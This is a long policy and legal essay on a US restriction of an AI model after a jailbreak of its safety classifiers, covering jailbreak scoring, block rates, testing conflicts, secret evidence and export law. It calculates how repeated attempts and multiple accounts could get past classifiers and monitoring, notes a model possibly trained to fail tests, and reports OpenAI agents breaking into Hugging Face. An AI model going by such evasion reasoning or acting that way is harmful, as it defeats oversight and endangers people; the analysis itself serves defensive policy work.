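*Jailbreak Evaluation* describes the 0-to-10 score that 0DIN uses to rank jailbreaks submitted by researchers. Up to 4 points depend on how many developers and models a jailbreak affects, and none depend on how the output compares with existing tools. A jailbreak that made every leading model recite something from a textbook could therefore score at least 4 on 0DIN's scale and zero on Anthropic's. The 0DIN score would be more useful to a developer deciding which filters to repair than to an official deciding whether anyone is in danger.

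By November the work had moved to a wider industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI as well as Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported that the Forum had proposed a similar rating system, covering capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. Developers are therefore still writing the scale that will be used to grade their own products. According to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*, member companies agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks, so they already had a way to exchange such ratings.

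### Scoring the Fable 5 finding twice

The July draft gives very different results for Amazon's finding, depending on whose facts go into it.

| Criterion | Anthropic's facts | Officials' facts |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, because eight other models produced the same demonstration | Near the top, because users could reach the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5 |
| Breadth | Low, because the technique released one kind of borderline behaviour | High, because it opened up the whole range of cyber tasks |
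| Ease of weaponisation | Low, because the researchers had to do several steps by hand | Unknown |
| Discoverability | Low, because Amazon reported it privately | Probably higher, because five other companies had also found a workaround |
| Result | CJS-0 | Probably CJS-3 or CJS-4 |

The disagreement is mostly about capability gain. If Anthropic's account is correct, the scoring ends there, without using the other three rows. If the officials are right, even a technique known only to a few companies would need an urgent response.

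Anthropic's score of zero for capability gain is less certain than it looks. According to Katie Moussouris, Amazon's researchers tested the bypass on code with known or planted flaws. That is a sensible way to check whether a filter works, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the bypass could help someone find an unknown flaw. If they had tested it today on Log4Shell, which is already known, Anthropic's scale would give a zero even if the same technique could find an equally serious flaw that nobody knew about.

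More seriously, the officials have published no evidence for their score. The draft would still let reviewers raise the level from a low starting score if the other five companies had found different weaknesses that attackers could combine with what Amazon found. To make that argument, officials would have to show the reports to whoever did the rating.

### A minor bypass as an early warning

The government's best reply is that the first bypass may be a sign of a wider failure. If the classifiers allowed the researchers' request because they misclassified it, they might misclassify a much more dangerous one in the same way. That would matter less with a weaker model, which has few dangerous capabilities for an attacker to exploit. Similarly, airlines ground a plane with a small crack in its wing before anyone knows how far the crack goes.

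How much a minor bypass should worry an official depends on how often testers find one in sound systems. Suppose the official starts with a 10% estimate that Fable 5's filters have a serious general weakness, and expects testers to find a minor bypass within days in 90% of systems with such a weakness. If testers would also find one in 60% of sound systems, the discovery raises the estimate to only about 14%. If they would find one in just 10% of sound systems, the estimate rises to 50%.

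The lower figure seems closer to the truth, because Anthropic expects "many minor jailbreaks" of its models. An official willing to restrict the model at 14% should also ask whether 10% was already enough. If it was, Amazon's finding was not the real reason for acting.

Within days, testers can do much of the work of checking whether the technique reaches anything more dangerous. This is the strongest argument for a short restriction, but it only weakly supports a long one. By 30 June, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak of Fable 5, and FAR.AI's attacks failed in July. Anthropic had changed the filters by the time the model returned, so neither fact shows that the original filters were sound. Still, the wider failure that officials feared had not appeared in public.

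### Reading "over 99% blocked"

Anthropic says its new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. A persistent attacker could still get through by trying repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the attacker would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99^100) and about a 95% chance in 300.

Real attempts are not independent. The successes may all come from one wording, in which case an attacker who finds it can use it every time, or from requests so harmless that the attacker gains nothing by repeating them. The percentage alone does not show which is the case.

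The content of a leak matters more than the leak rate. Anthropic plays down the value of what gets past its classifier. If 1% of attempts got through and one leak in 50 were useful, 100 independent attempts would produce something useful only about 2% of the time. A serious attack also usually takes many steps. Someone who needed 20 forbidden answers, each taking 100 attempts on average, would have to send about 2,000 requests, and the classifier would block nearly all of them.

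Those blocked requests give the developer a chance to notice the attack. If it closed an account after ten of them, an attacker with one account would have about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. With ten accounts, the chance would return to 63%, so monitoring works well only if the developer can tell that the accounts belong to the same person. An official should therefore ask how quickly the developer spots repeated attempts and how hard it is to open a new account, as well as the block rate.

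Block rates from different sources rarely measure the same thing. Anthropic's figure is for one known technique. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt from a varied set of attacks will succeed. For help with chemical weapons, the chance was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026. Both models block well over 90% of attempts, but if attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 50 to have an even chance of succeeding against Astra and only about 12 against Neon.

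The grader's error rate can also exceed the failure rate it is used to measure. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds benchmarks, used an AI model to judge responses in an early jailbreak test. The judge had a "false safe" rate of 17.1% and a "false unsafe" rate of 29.7%. If the second figure is the share of harmless responses it wrongly flagged, a model that truly failed 1% of the time would appear to fail about 30% of the time. Nobody could confirm a 99% block rate with that judge unless people checked its results.

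### Who did the testing

A tester's interests matter less when the tester reports a bypass than when the tester reports finding none. If a competitor reports a jailbreak, the developer can check it by repeating it, whatever the competitor's motives. But nobody can check a failed search without redoing all the work, so an official has to trust that the testers tried hard. Motives also affect how a tester describes a bypass, since "we got past a filter" and "we unlocked a cyberweapon" can describe the same transcript.

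Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and sells Claude to its cloud customers, so it stood to lose money if Fable 5 went offline, which makes its report more credible. But it also builds competing models, which gave it an opposing interest. Neither interest shows how serious the finding was.

Developers have good reason to look for faults before launch, when they are easier to fix, and to play down those that outsiders find afterwards. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that even when well-connected researchers report faults, companies dispute the severity, decide alone when to update safeguards, and do not guarantee that they will act. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests unreleased models for many developers, so he knows the process well but also has an interest in a larger role for outside testers.

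Contractors want the developer to hire them again, which may discourage harsh reports, although a firm that never finds anything will not look useful either. Paying for each jailbreak gives testers a stronger reason to keep looking, but they will look for whatever earns the money. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a programme that asked researchers for universal jailbreaks of unreleased classifiers. Such a programme could miss many narrow but harmful bypasses because researchers have no reason to report them.

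State testers may depend on the developer for access, though not for money. The UK AI Security Institute can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees, so an embarrassing report could lead the company to refuse access to its next model. CAISI (now CAISSI) had a different problem in June. Its parent department had ordered the restriction, so finding that the original safeguards were adequate would have embarrassed its superiors. If CAISI's researchers did call both the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong", as Anthropic reported, their praise for the old ones is more persuasive because it went against their department's interests.

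Developers' safety frameworks often do not address these conflicts. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks sometimes lack "genuinely independent audits" and sometimes leave unclear who has the authority to decide. In a dispute, the developer and the government could each choose a team. Both teams would get the same access and time, and the same fee whatever they find, plus a bonus for any bypass the other team can reproduce. The test could also include an older version of the filters with a weakness unknown to both teams. If a team misses that weakness, its failure to break the new filters should carry little weight.

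## Evidence that one side may not see

Anthropic could argue about what Amazon's researchers had found because it had a copy of their report, which one outside expert had also read. The NSA has never published its assessment of the same findings, so independent experts can't check it for mistakes. The assessment may well be right, but testers make mistakes even in published benchmarks and trials, and there is no reason to think they make fewer in secret ones.

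### Three reasons for secrecy

Governments and developers withhold evidence to protect intelligence sources and trade secrets and to avoid helping attackers. Withholding evidence prevents a different kind of checking in each case.

Suppose the NSA intercepts a message in which a foreign group discusses using a model to attack power stations. If the agency reveals the message, the group will learn that someone is listening. If the agency keeps it secret, it mostly hides evidence for the claim that the model is dangerous, and the developer can't find out whether the message was genuine, whether it was about a different model, or whether the group had the skill to carry out an attack.

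A working jailbreak or an unrepaired software flaw would help attackers directly, so testers have good reason to keep the details from the public. But if they withhold the details, nobody else can repeat their test, which hides evidence about the model's capabilities and safeguards. The risk of helping attackers is a poor reason to withhold the details from the developer, which already has the model without its safeguards and can't repair a jailbreak it hasn't seen.

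Trade secrets usually prevent the government and outside experts from checking a company's claims. A company may refuse to explain how its filters work because a competitor could copy them, and officials then can't judge how the filters would handle an attack that nobody has tried yet. Trade secrets are the easiest kind of secret to deal with. In American patent cases, one company's outside experts routinely read the other's source code on a computer with no internet connection, and they are not allowed to tell their client what they saw.

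A government file on Fable 5 might include Amazon's technique, what the NSA knows about foreign hackers, and Anthropic's description of its classifiers. Officials could show Anthropic the technique without revealing anything about the hackers, but only if they separated the two instead of marking the whole file secret.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump ordered a secret test of AI models' hacking abilities ten days before the government shut down Fable 5. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop this "classified benchmarking process". They also had to set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model has reached it, after consulting other officials. The agencies share their assessments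 with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer is not guaranteed to see its own model's result.

The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for working with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", the organisations that get it early. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

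The order does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models. That limit applies only to the section on testing and leaves agencies with the powers they already had, so the Commerce Department could still use export controls against Anthropic. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer can't sue if the NSA's director ignores part of it.

A president can't remove developers' constitutional rights by executive order, but those rights mainly protect people when the government takes something from them. A developer that agrees to delay a release, perhaps because it fears an export order, may have no official decision to challenge. A voluntary process can therefore give a developer less access to the evidence than a formal ban would.

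The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the threshold, and that the public would have no chance to comment on the criteria. In the EU, by contrast, a developer can work out for itself whether a model's training has passed 10^25 operations.

### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that White House staff went through the framework on 4 August with invited companies, which agreed to the arrangement. Other companies were not told what it contained.

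Some of the framework's contents leaked. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. A developer would therefore struggle to prove that its model isn't covered. The framework leaves out open models, although nobody can withdraw them after release. Officials from several offices review the models, and they must store them securely and log everyone who uses them.

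The non-profit Protect Democracy asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) seeks the framework's text, the names of the companies taking part, the terms they accepted, and information on how officials decide who gets early access, but not the classified benchmarks or thresholds. Without these details, Protect Democracy argued, courts "cannot review action they cannot identify", Congress can't oversee the programme, and excluded companies can't know why they were left out.

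In mid-September the government released 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 matching records, 60 pages in all, and would release none. The government's list, described in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), includes the seven-page framework, a draft executive order that discusses legal authority, and 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access.

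The government seems to have a stronger case for withholding its list of trusted partners than for withholding the framework itself. It says it derived the list from developers' confidential customer lists. The list could also help hackers choose targets if they wanted to steal access to an unreleased model. For the framework, the government relies partly on an exemption for classified information, but a White House official told Axios in August that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it since, or may be claiming that only parts of it are classified. The government also relies on an exemption for communications within the government, although officials had already gone through the document with companies.

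Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these exemptions by 6 November, and there has been no sign of one since. As of early December 2026, the framework is still secret.

### Fewer public test results

The government has also cut back what its civilian testers publish. Amrith Ramkumar first reported this in the Wall Street Journal on 9 June, the day Anthropic released Fable 5, in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. According to Gizmodo's summary, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, unnamed sources said that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI (now CAISSI) to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the executive order. The officials were increasingly worried that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would keep testing models and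 sharing its findings inside the government.

In a letter on 26 June, Republican senator Budd (2026) asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser to let CAISI publish its findings "to the extent possible". Budd supported the NSA's role but argued that publishing them helps other researchers and alerts American companies to unsafe Chinese models.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported on 8 November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The pause was not complete, since CAISI and the UK institute published their evaluation of Kimi K3 in July and NIST published draft guidance on uplift studies in November. But the evaluation was about a Chinese model and the guidance was about methods, so neither would help the public judge a dispute over a new American model.

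### What secrecy protects

The government has a good argument for keeping its threshold secret. If the NSA announced that it considered any model dangerous that could break into a particular kind of network, and then named those models, a hostile intelligence service would know which models to steal and which networks to attack. Rival developers would also learn how far ahead the leading American models were.

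A public test would also stop working, because its answers would get into training data. A developer that knew the tasks and the threshold could train its model to score just below the threshold. That would be welcome if the training removed a dangerous ability, but it might only teach the model to fail those tasks.

These arguments have limits. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish detailed hacking scores for their models, so attackers would learn less from an official announcement. Keeping the tasks secret prevents most of the cheating, even if the threshold is public. The arguments also apply mainly to public disclosure. A developer already knows roughly what its own model can do, so telling it the score in confidence reveals much less, although its staff could leak the score or hackers could steal it.

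Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests that officials keep the detailed benchmarks classified but publish a simpler measure, based on computing power or general capability, so that developers would know whether to expect a review. Publishing this measure would not help a developer dispute the review's result.

### A developer disputes a secret score

Suppose the agency in the pumping-station case gives the model a classified hacking test and tells the developer only that the model is over the threshold. The developer is surprised, because the model did much worse in its own tests. According to the agency's file, the model solved 124 of 200 tasks, or 62%, and the threshold is 60%. The developer doesn't know any of this, or that:

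- the agency tested a version three weeks older than the one due for release
- the model had ten attempts at each task, whereas the developer's own tests allowed one
- in 12 of the tasks the model solved, someone had left the answer in a file it could read
- officials lowered the threshold from 65% to 60% after seeing the score
- a competitor's model, already on sale, scores 61% on the same test

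Only some of these are mistakes, but a fair decision would consider all of them. Courts and engineers have several ways to let a developer find them without making the test public, and each would reveal something different.

### Notice and the unclassified evidence

In 2012 Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon, near airspace that the US Navy used for training. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that reviews foreign purchases for security risks, objected. President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell the projects, and the company never saw the evidence behind the decision.

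In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court in Washington held that the government had taken Ralls's property without due process. The company had a right to know about the action and to see and respond to the unclassified evidence behind it, but it had no right to the classified evidence. Ralls and the government settled the following year, so no court decided whether the company's wind farms were a danger.

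In the example, the developer would probably learn which version the agency had tested, since that isn't sensitive, and could object that the version was out of date. It would learn nothing about the 12 leaked answers. If the agency classified the whole file, the developer might learn almost nothing.

In June, Anthropic had to guess that the order was based on Amazon's report, and the same right could have given it official confirmation. But the government could have argued that *Ralls* did not apply. Ralls lost property it already owned, whereas the letter to Anthropic restricted exports, and the Supreme Court said in 1904 that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries. Anthropic could have replied that the order also stopped its sales to Americans, as Lutnick reportedly intended.

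### A judge reading the file alone

American judges sometimes read classified evidence in private, without the other side or its lawyers present. The excluded party learns only that someone outside the agency that submitted the evidence has read it.

A judge could confirm that the agency had run the test and that 62% was above the threshold. If the file included dated memos, the judge might also notice that officials had changed the threshold. But ten attempts at each of 200 tasks could produce 2,000 transcripts, and a judge without technical help would be unlikely to find the leaked answers in them. Judges also tend to defer to officials on national security.

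In *Charkaoui v. Canada* (2007), the Supreme Court of Canada struck down a procedure that let a judge approve the detention of a foreigner as a security threat using evidence that neither the detainee nor any lawyer for the detainee had seen. The court reasoned that even a careful judge who heard only the government's side could not make up for the missing challenge from the other. Parliament responded by adding special advocates, described below.

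### Lawyers with security clearance

A lawyer with a security clearance can read classified evidence on a client's behalf. Lawyers for prisoners at Guantánamo Bay do this at a secure office near Washington. They can still talk to their clients afterward, but can't tell them what the evidence is.

American courts do not always require the government to disclose the evidence it relies on. In *Al Haramain v. Department of the Treasury* (2012), about an Oregon charity whose assets the government had frozen, a federal appeals court held that officials could use classified evidence but should have tried to reduce the unfairness, for example by writing an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance see the material. The charity still lost on this point because the judges thought the extra disclosure would not have changed the result.

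In a dispute about a model, the lawyer needs to bring an engineer who also has a clearance. The engineer could find the leaked answers in the transcripts. Without the 12 tasks whose answers leaked, the model solved 112 of 188, or 59.6%, just under the threshold. The lawyer could then argue that the test did not support the agency's decision.

The agency might worry that an engineer who had seen the tasks would train the next model on them. It could insist on an outside expert, or on someone who agreed not to work on training models for a year. It could also stop using any task the expert had seen. A more serious problem is that the government decides who gets a clearance, and the process can take months.

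### Special advocates

Britain uses special advocates, security-vetted barristers whom the government's law officers appoint to represent someone's interests in secret hearings. Parliament introduced them for deportation cases in 1997 and allowed them in most civil cases in 2013.

A special advocate can talk freely to the excluded person before seeing the secret material, which British lawyers call "closed". After seeing it, the advocate can't take instructions or ask the person anything about the case without the court's permission, and the government can object to a proposed question. This rule is stricter than the American one for cleared lawyers because even an innocent question might reveal what is in the file.

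Special advocates have found mistakes in secret evidence. The British government gave conflicting secret evidence about the same false passport in two separate deportation cases. The contradiction came to light in 2006 only because one special advocate happened to be working on both.

But special advocates have complained that they have no practical way to call their own evidence, which would be a serious handicap in a technical dispute. In the example, the advocate might see that the model had opened a file called "solutions", but could not ask the developer's engineers whether that mattered. The developer's best chance would be to explain to the advocate, before the advocate saw the secret evidence, how hacking tests usually go wrong and what to look for.

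### A summary that is enough to answer

Officials can also keep the evidence secret but give the excluded party the gist of it. In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled on "control orders", which restricted the movements of terrorism suspects. It held that suspects must be told enough about the allegations to give their special advocates effective instructions, even if the government would rather keep that information secret. A hearing was unfair if the government disclosed only general assertions and relied decisively on closed evidence.

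The rule doesn't apply to every case. In 2011 the UK Supreme Court did not require such a summary for an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance and was suing for discrimination, because it considered losing a job less serious than losing one's liberty. In American criminal trials, a judge can let prosecutors replace classified evidence with a summary only if the summary gives the defendant substantially the same ability to mount a defence.

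The agency could usefully summarize its test in one sentence: the model solved 124 of 200 tasks with ten attempts at each, and the threshold was 60%. The developer would then see why its own score was lower, and could calculate the uncertainty. If the 200 tasks are a random sample of the hacking tasks that matter, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 69%. A model that could really solve only 58% of such tasks would score 62% or more about one time in seven.

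None of this would help an attacker much. If the agency wanted to keep its threshold secret, it could give the number of tasks and attempts and say only that the score was within three percentage points of the threshold. The developer could still argue that the result was too close to justify a ban.

### What courts have said against secret evidence

Even judges who accept some secrecy have been uncomfortable with cases that depend on it. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), an American engineer had lost his security clearance, and with it his job, because of statements by people he was never allowed to question. The US Supreme Court said that when the government seriously injures someone on the basis of disputed facts, that person must be able to see the evidence and show that it is untrue. The court held that neither Congress nor the President had clearly authorised such a procedure, but it did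 not declare secret evidence unconstitutional.

A federal appeals court went further in *American-Arab Anti-Discrimination Committee v. Reno* (1995). The government wanted to use secret evidence to refuse legal residence to two men it accused of belonging to a terrorist group. The judges thought this use of secret evidence should be "presumptively unconstitutional" because mistakes were so likely when the accused could not respond.

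The court that decided *Ralls* has been more willing to accept classified evidence, especially against organisations that the State Department lists as terrorist groups. But in 2010 it said it had never decided whether the government could win a case that depended on secret evidence, because the unclassified evidence had been enough in its earlier cases.

Secret evidence can also matter less than officials suggest. In 2009 the UK Treasury barred British financial firms from dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank it linked to Iran's nuclear programme. When the case reached the UK Supreme Court in 2013, the government persuaded the judges to hold the court's first closed hearing. The judges later said the secret material had made no difference to their reasoning, and a majority ruled for the bank.

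A government that wants its decision to survive such a challenge should therefore base as much of its case as it can on evidence the developer is allowed to see. For Fable 5, that would have meant relying mainly on Amazon's report and using the NSA's assessment as support. Officials would then have found it harder to defend their claim that the bypass gave access to everything Mythos 5 could do.

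### Running the test again in a secure facility

Legal procedures help a developer criticise a result, but the developer could also ask to repeat the test. Its engineers would bring the model to a government facility, run the secret tasks there under supervision, and leave without any of the test material.

In the example, they could test the version due for release. If it solved 108 of the 200 tasks, or 54%, the agency would have to explain why a score from an older version should count. They could also allow one attempt at each task and see whether the result matched their own. Rerunning the same tasks would repeat some mistakes, though, including the 12 leaked answers, which would go unnoticed unless someone read the transcripts.

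Much of what a rerun needs may already exist. Under the August framework, as Axios described it, officials hold unreleased models in high-security storage and log who uses them. They could let a few of the developer's staff into that facility when a result is in dispute.

### A neutral evaluator

An independent organisation with access to both the model and the test could check more than either side. It could see the secret tasks and judge how relevant they were to attacking a pumping station. It could also test other companies' models, which the developer can't do because competitors won't give it versions without safeguards. If a model already on sale scored about the same, the organisation could report this without naming the model, which would weaken the agency's uplift claim.

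Britain tried something similar with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. In 2010 the company opened a centre in Oxfordshire where staff with British security clearances inspected its products and source code. Huawei paid for the centre, and from 2014 a board led by a senior British cybersecurity official oversaw it. In 2018 the board reported that the centre could not be sure the code it had inspected was the code running in British networks. An AI evaluator would likewise have to confirm that the model it tested is the one customers use.

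An organisation that both developers and governments would trust is hard to find. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate. They reconstructed the attack from about 1,300 transcripts and published their findings within about six weeks, as Protect Democracy noted in its complaint. But OpenAI chose the investigators and decided what they could see.

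The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argued that CAISI, rather than an intelligence agency, should lead government evaluations. A civilian body could more easily publish its methods. But CAISI belongs to the department that issued the June order. According to ABC News, it has a budget of only $10 million a year and no permanent director, and its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. A developer in a dispute with the White House would have little reason to consider CAISI neutral.

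### Secret questions, published method

An agency can publish how a test works while keeping most of the questions secret, as schools do when they release past exam papers. It would explain how experts chose the tasks, how many attempts a model gets and how the scoring works. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported in July that NIST would grade models on data available only through its own platform, which is a similar approach.

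Suppose the agency picks 20 of its 200 tasks at random and publishes them. The developer can check whether they are realistic and whether any contain leaked answers. Twenty tasks are too few to confirm the score, because the margin of error is about 21 percentage points either way. But if the developer's model solved only five of them under the published conditions, something would probably be wrong with the secret score or with one side's setup, because a model that really solved 62% of such tasks would do that badly less than one time in 500.

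The agency would have to replace the tasks it published before using the test again. Experts need a long time to write good hacking tasks, so the agency might prefer to release only a few.

### Committing to a result in advance

Cryptography offers an easy way to reveal whether officials moved the threshold after seeing the score, which none of these checks would reliably do.

Before testing the model, the agency writes down the tasks, the scoring rules and the threshold. It then runs the document through a hash function, a mathematical procedure that turns any file into a short code, and publishes the code. Changing a single character of the document produces a completely different code. Nobody can practically recover the document from the code or find another document that produces the same one. In a dispute, a judge or a cleared lawyer can run the document through the same function and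 compare the result with the published code. In the example, a document with a threshold of 60% would not match, because the original threshold was 65%.

The agency has to add a long random number to the document before calculating the code. If it published a code for the threshold alone, anyone could calculate the code for every whole number from 0 to 100 and see which matched. It should also publish only one code for each test. Otherwise it could prepare several documents with different thresholds and later produce whichever suited it.

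If each task had a separate code, the agency could reveal one disputed task and prove it was in the original test while keeping the other 199 secret. Developers could use the same method for their own tests. A company that published a code for its results before a launch could not change them undetected after the government objected, though it could still leave out a test it never recorded.

A commitment proves only that nobody changed the document. The original threshold may have been badly chosen, and the tasks may have little to do with real attacks. But publishing the code reveals nothing useful to an attacker, so the government's reasons for secrecy don't apply to it. Officials wouldn't need a new law either, because the June order already lets them share assessments "as appropriate". They could decide to give a developer at least a code before the test and a short summary after it.

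## Who decides, how fast, and who can overturn the decision

A developer that finds a mistake in the government's evidence still has to take it to someone who can change the decision. In June that was Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who both issued and lifted the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. No judge or independent body seems to have ruled on the order before he lifted it.

A complete procedure would have six parts: an emergency order, notice of the reasons, a chance to answer them, a final decision, review by someone outside the department, and an expiry date. For an is-informed letter, American law provides amply for the emergency order but very little for the other five.

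### The emergency order

An is-informed letter binds the company as soon as it arrives. Commerce had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the June letter the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two provisions that the letter cited. One is a regulation about military-intelligence users in countries including China, Russia and Venezuela. The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

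Under the regulation, Commerce can demand a licence if there is an "unacceptable risk" that foreign military intelligence will get or use the item. This standard gives no probability and does not specify what evidence an official needs. As the Harvard essay points out, the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible, and it covered all foreign nationals although the regulation concerns only certain countries.

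The statute is more demanding. It allows interim controls on technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with public comment. That process requires officials to consider how far other countries have developed the same technology and whether a control would limit its spread, which is close to asking about marginal uplift. Officials have not said whether they did this for either model, and Kessler confirmed that the order skipped interagency review.

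Congress has written clearer emergency powers elsewhere. The Food and Drug Administration can suspend a food factory's registration, which stops the factory from selling food, if there is a "reasonable probability" that its food will cause serious harm or death. The agency must offer the factory a hearing within two business days. "Reasonable probability" is still vague, but the factory can at least argue that the evidence doesn't meet that standard.

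### Is remote use an "export"?

Fable 5's users send requests to the model over the internet and get answers back, but they never receive a copy of it, so it is unclear whether export law applies. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) considered the government's authority plausible but called the letter "standardless". He had filed a brief supporting Anthropic in its separate case against the Pentagon, so he had no obvious wish to help the government.

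According to Rozenshtein, the answer depends on what the government was trying to control. The model's weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But a control on the weights would affect only Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom are needed to repair the safeguards.

Officials could instead treat certain answers as exports. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and an answer that helps someone build a hacking tool might qualify. To justify blocking every answer on that basis, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous ones, so the legal argument would depend on the safeguards claim.

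The broadest theory is that any foreign use of the model is an export. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American online software. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law does not already cover it.

The Harvard essay is more sceptical. Technology counts as exported to a foreigner inside the United States only if it is "released" to them. In 2016, Commerce's export-control bureau explained that potential access is not a release and that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily one. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Commerce could reply that a competitor can copy a model by training another on its answers, a practice called distillation that Anthropic has often complained about. But the rules let companies give foreigners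 in the United States the compiled form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct the original code from it with enough work. According to the essay, there is no good reason to treat distillation differently.

A court could decide whether remote use is an export without hearing any evidence about hacking. If it is not an export, much of the order was unlawful, however dangerous Fable 5 was. Otherwise, the order may have been lawful even if the jailbreak was trivial.

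### Notice of the reasons and a chance to answer

Export law does not require the government to explain an is-informed letter or to hear from the company before sending one. Any right to notice has to come from the Constitution, as it did in *Ralls*. The best recent guide to what courts expect is the dispute over the Pentagon's decision in March to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The dispute went to two courts because the Pentagon used two laws.

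The federal court in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government's whole case rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon. The memo's main claim was that Anthropic could switch off or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic learned of this claim only after it had sued, and then explained that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it and that the Pentagon tests every new version before using it. The government offered no contrary evidence and stopped relying on the claim. Judge Rita Lin concluded that the memo reflected a "core misunderstanding" of the technology, which Anthropic could easily have corrected if asked.

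Earlier notice might not have changed the result, because Lin also found that the stated reasons were a pretext for punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. But officials would have found it harder to rely on the memo after reading Anthropic's answer.

Lin accepted that a real emergency can justify acting first, for example when a suspected terrorist group might move its money. She found no such urgency here, since the Pentagon decides when to install a new model. She relied partly on a ruling nine days earlier by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, about Hesai, a Chinese company that the Pentagon had listed as a military company. The court held that the government must notify a company, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply before calling it a security risk, unless there is a specific need for urgency.

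Five weeks after *Hesai*, a panel of the same appeals court was more lenient toward the Pentagon in Anthropic's other case. According to Anthropic's court brief (2026), the company received notice on 4 March but did not get the formal determination until 19 March. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the panel held that the Pentagon could act first and hear from Anthropic afterwards because it needed to move quickly. The panel also held that any failure to give earlier notice was harmless, because Anthropic had since seen the supporting material and replied, and the Pentagon had rejected its arguments on 3 June.

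That reasoning makes a right to early notice almost impossible to enforce. An agency can skip the notice, reject the company's objections later, and then cite that rejection as proof that earlier objections would also have failed. Lin refused to assume this, since an official who has not yet committed to a decision may be easier to persuade.

The government would have had a better claim of urgency in June than in March, because a working bypass of a model on public sale is more pressing than a contract dispute. But urgency explains only why officials would not wait for an answer, not why their letter didn't name the technique that worried them, since naming it would not have delayed the letter.

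### The final decision

Once an emergency order is in force, one way for a developer to seek relief under export law is to apply for a licence, which can take 90 days. The regulations presume refusal for exports that might reach foreign military intelligence, so the developer has the burden of persuasion. The licensing system also assumes that exporters know their customers, which is unrealistic for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

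The other route is an appeal to the under secretary who runs BIS. In June that was Kessler, who would have been reviewing a letter signed by his own boss. He later defended the letter to Congress. The restriction normally stays in force during such an appeal. Anthropic negotiated instead, and the government never published what the company had to show before the models could return.

The Pentagon's rules are better as written. They require a risk assessment from the under secretary responsible for intelligence, and the law requires the Pentagon to consider less intrusive measures and tell Congress why they would not work. Michael, who wrote the assessment, was instead in charge of research and engineering and was negotiating Anthropic's contract at the time. The six notices to congressional committees were identical and did not discuss alternatives. Lin held that the Pentagon had broken both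 its own rules and the statute.

### What a court can review under export law

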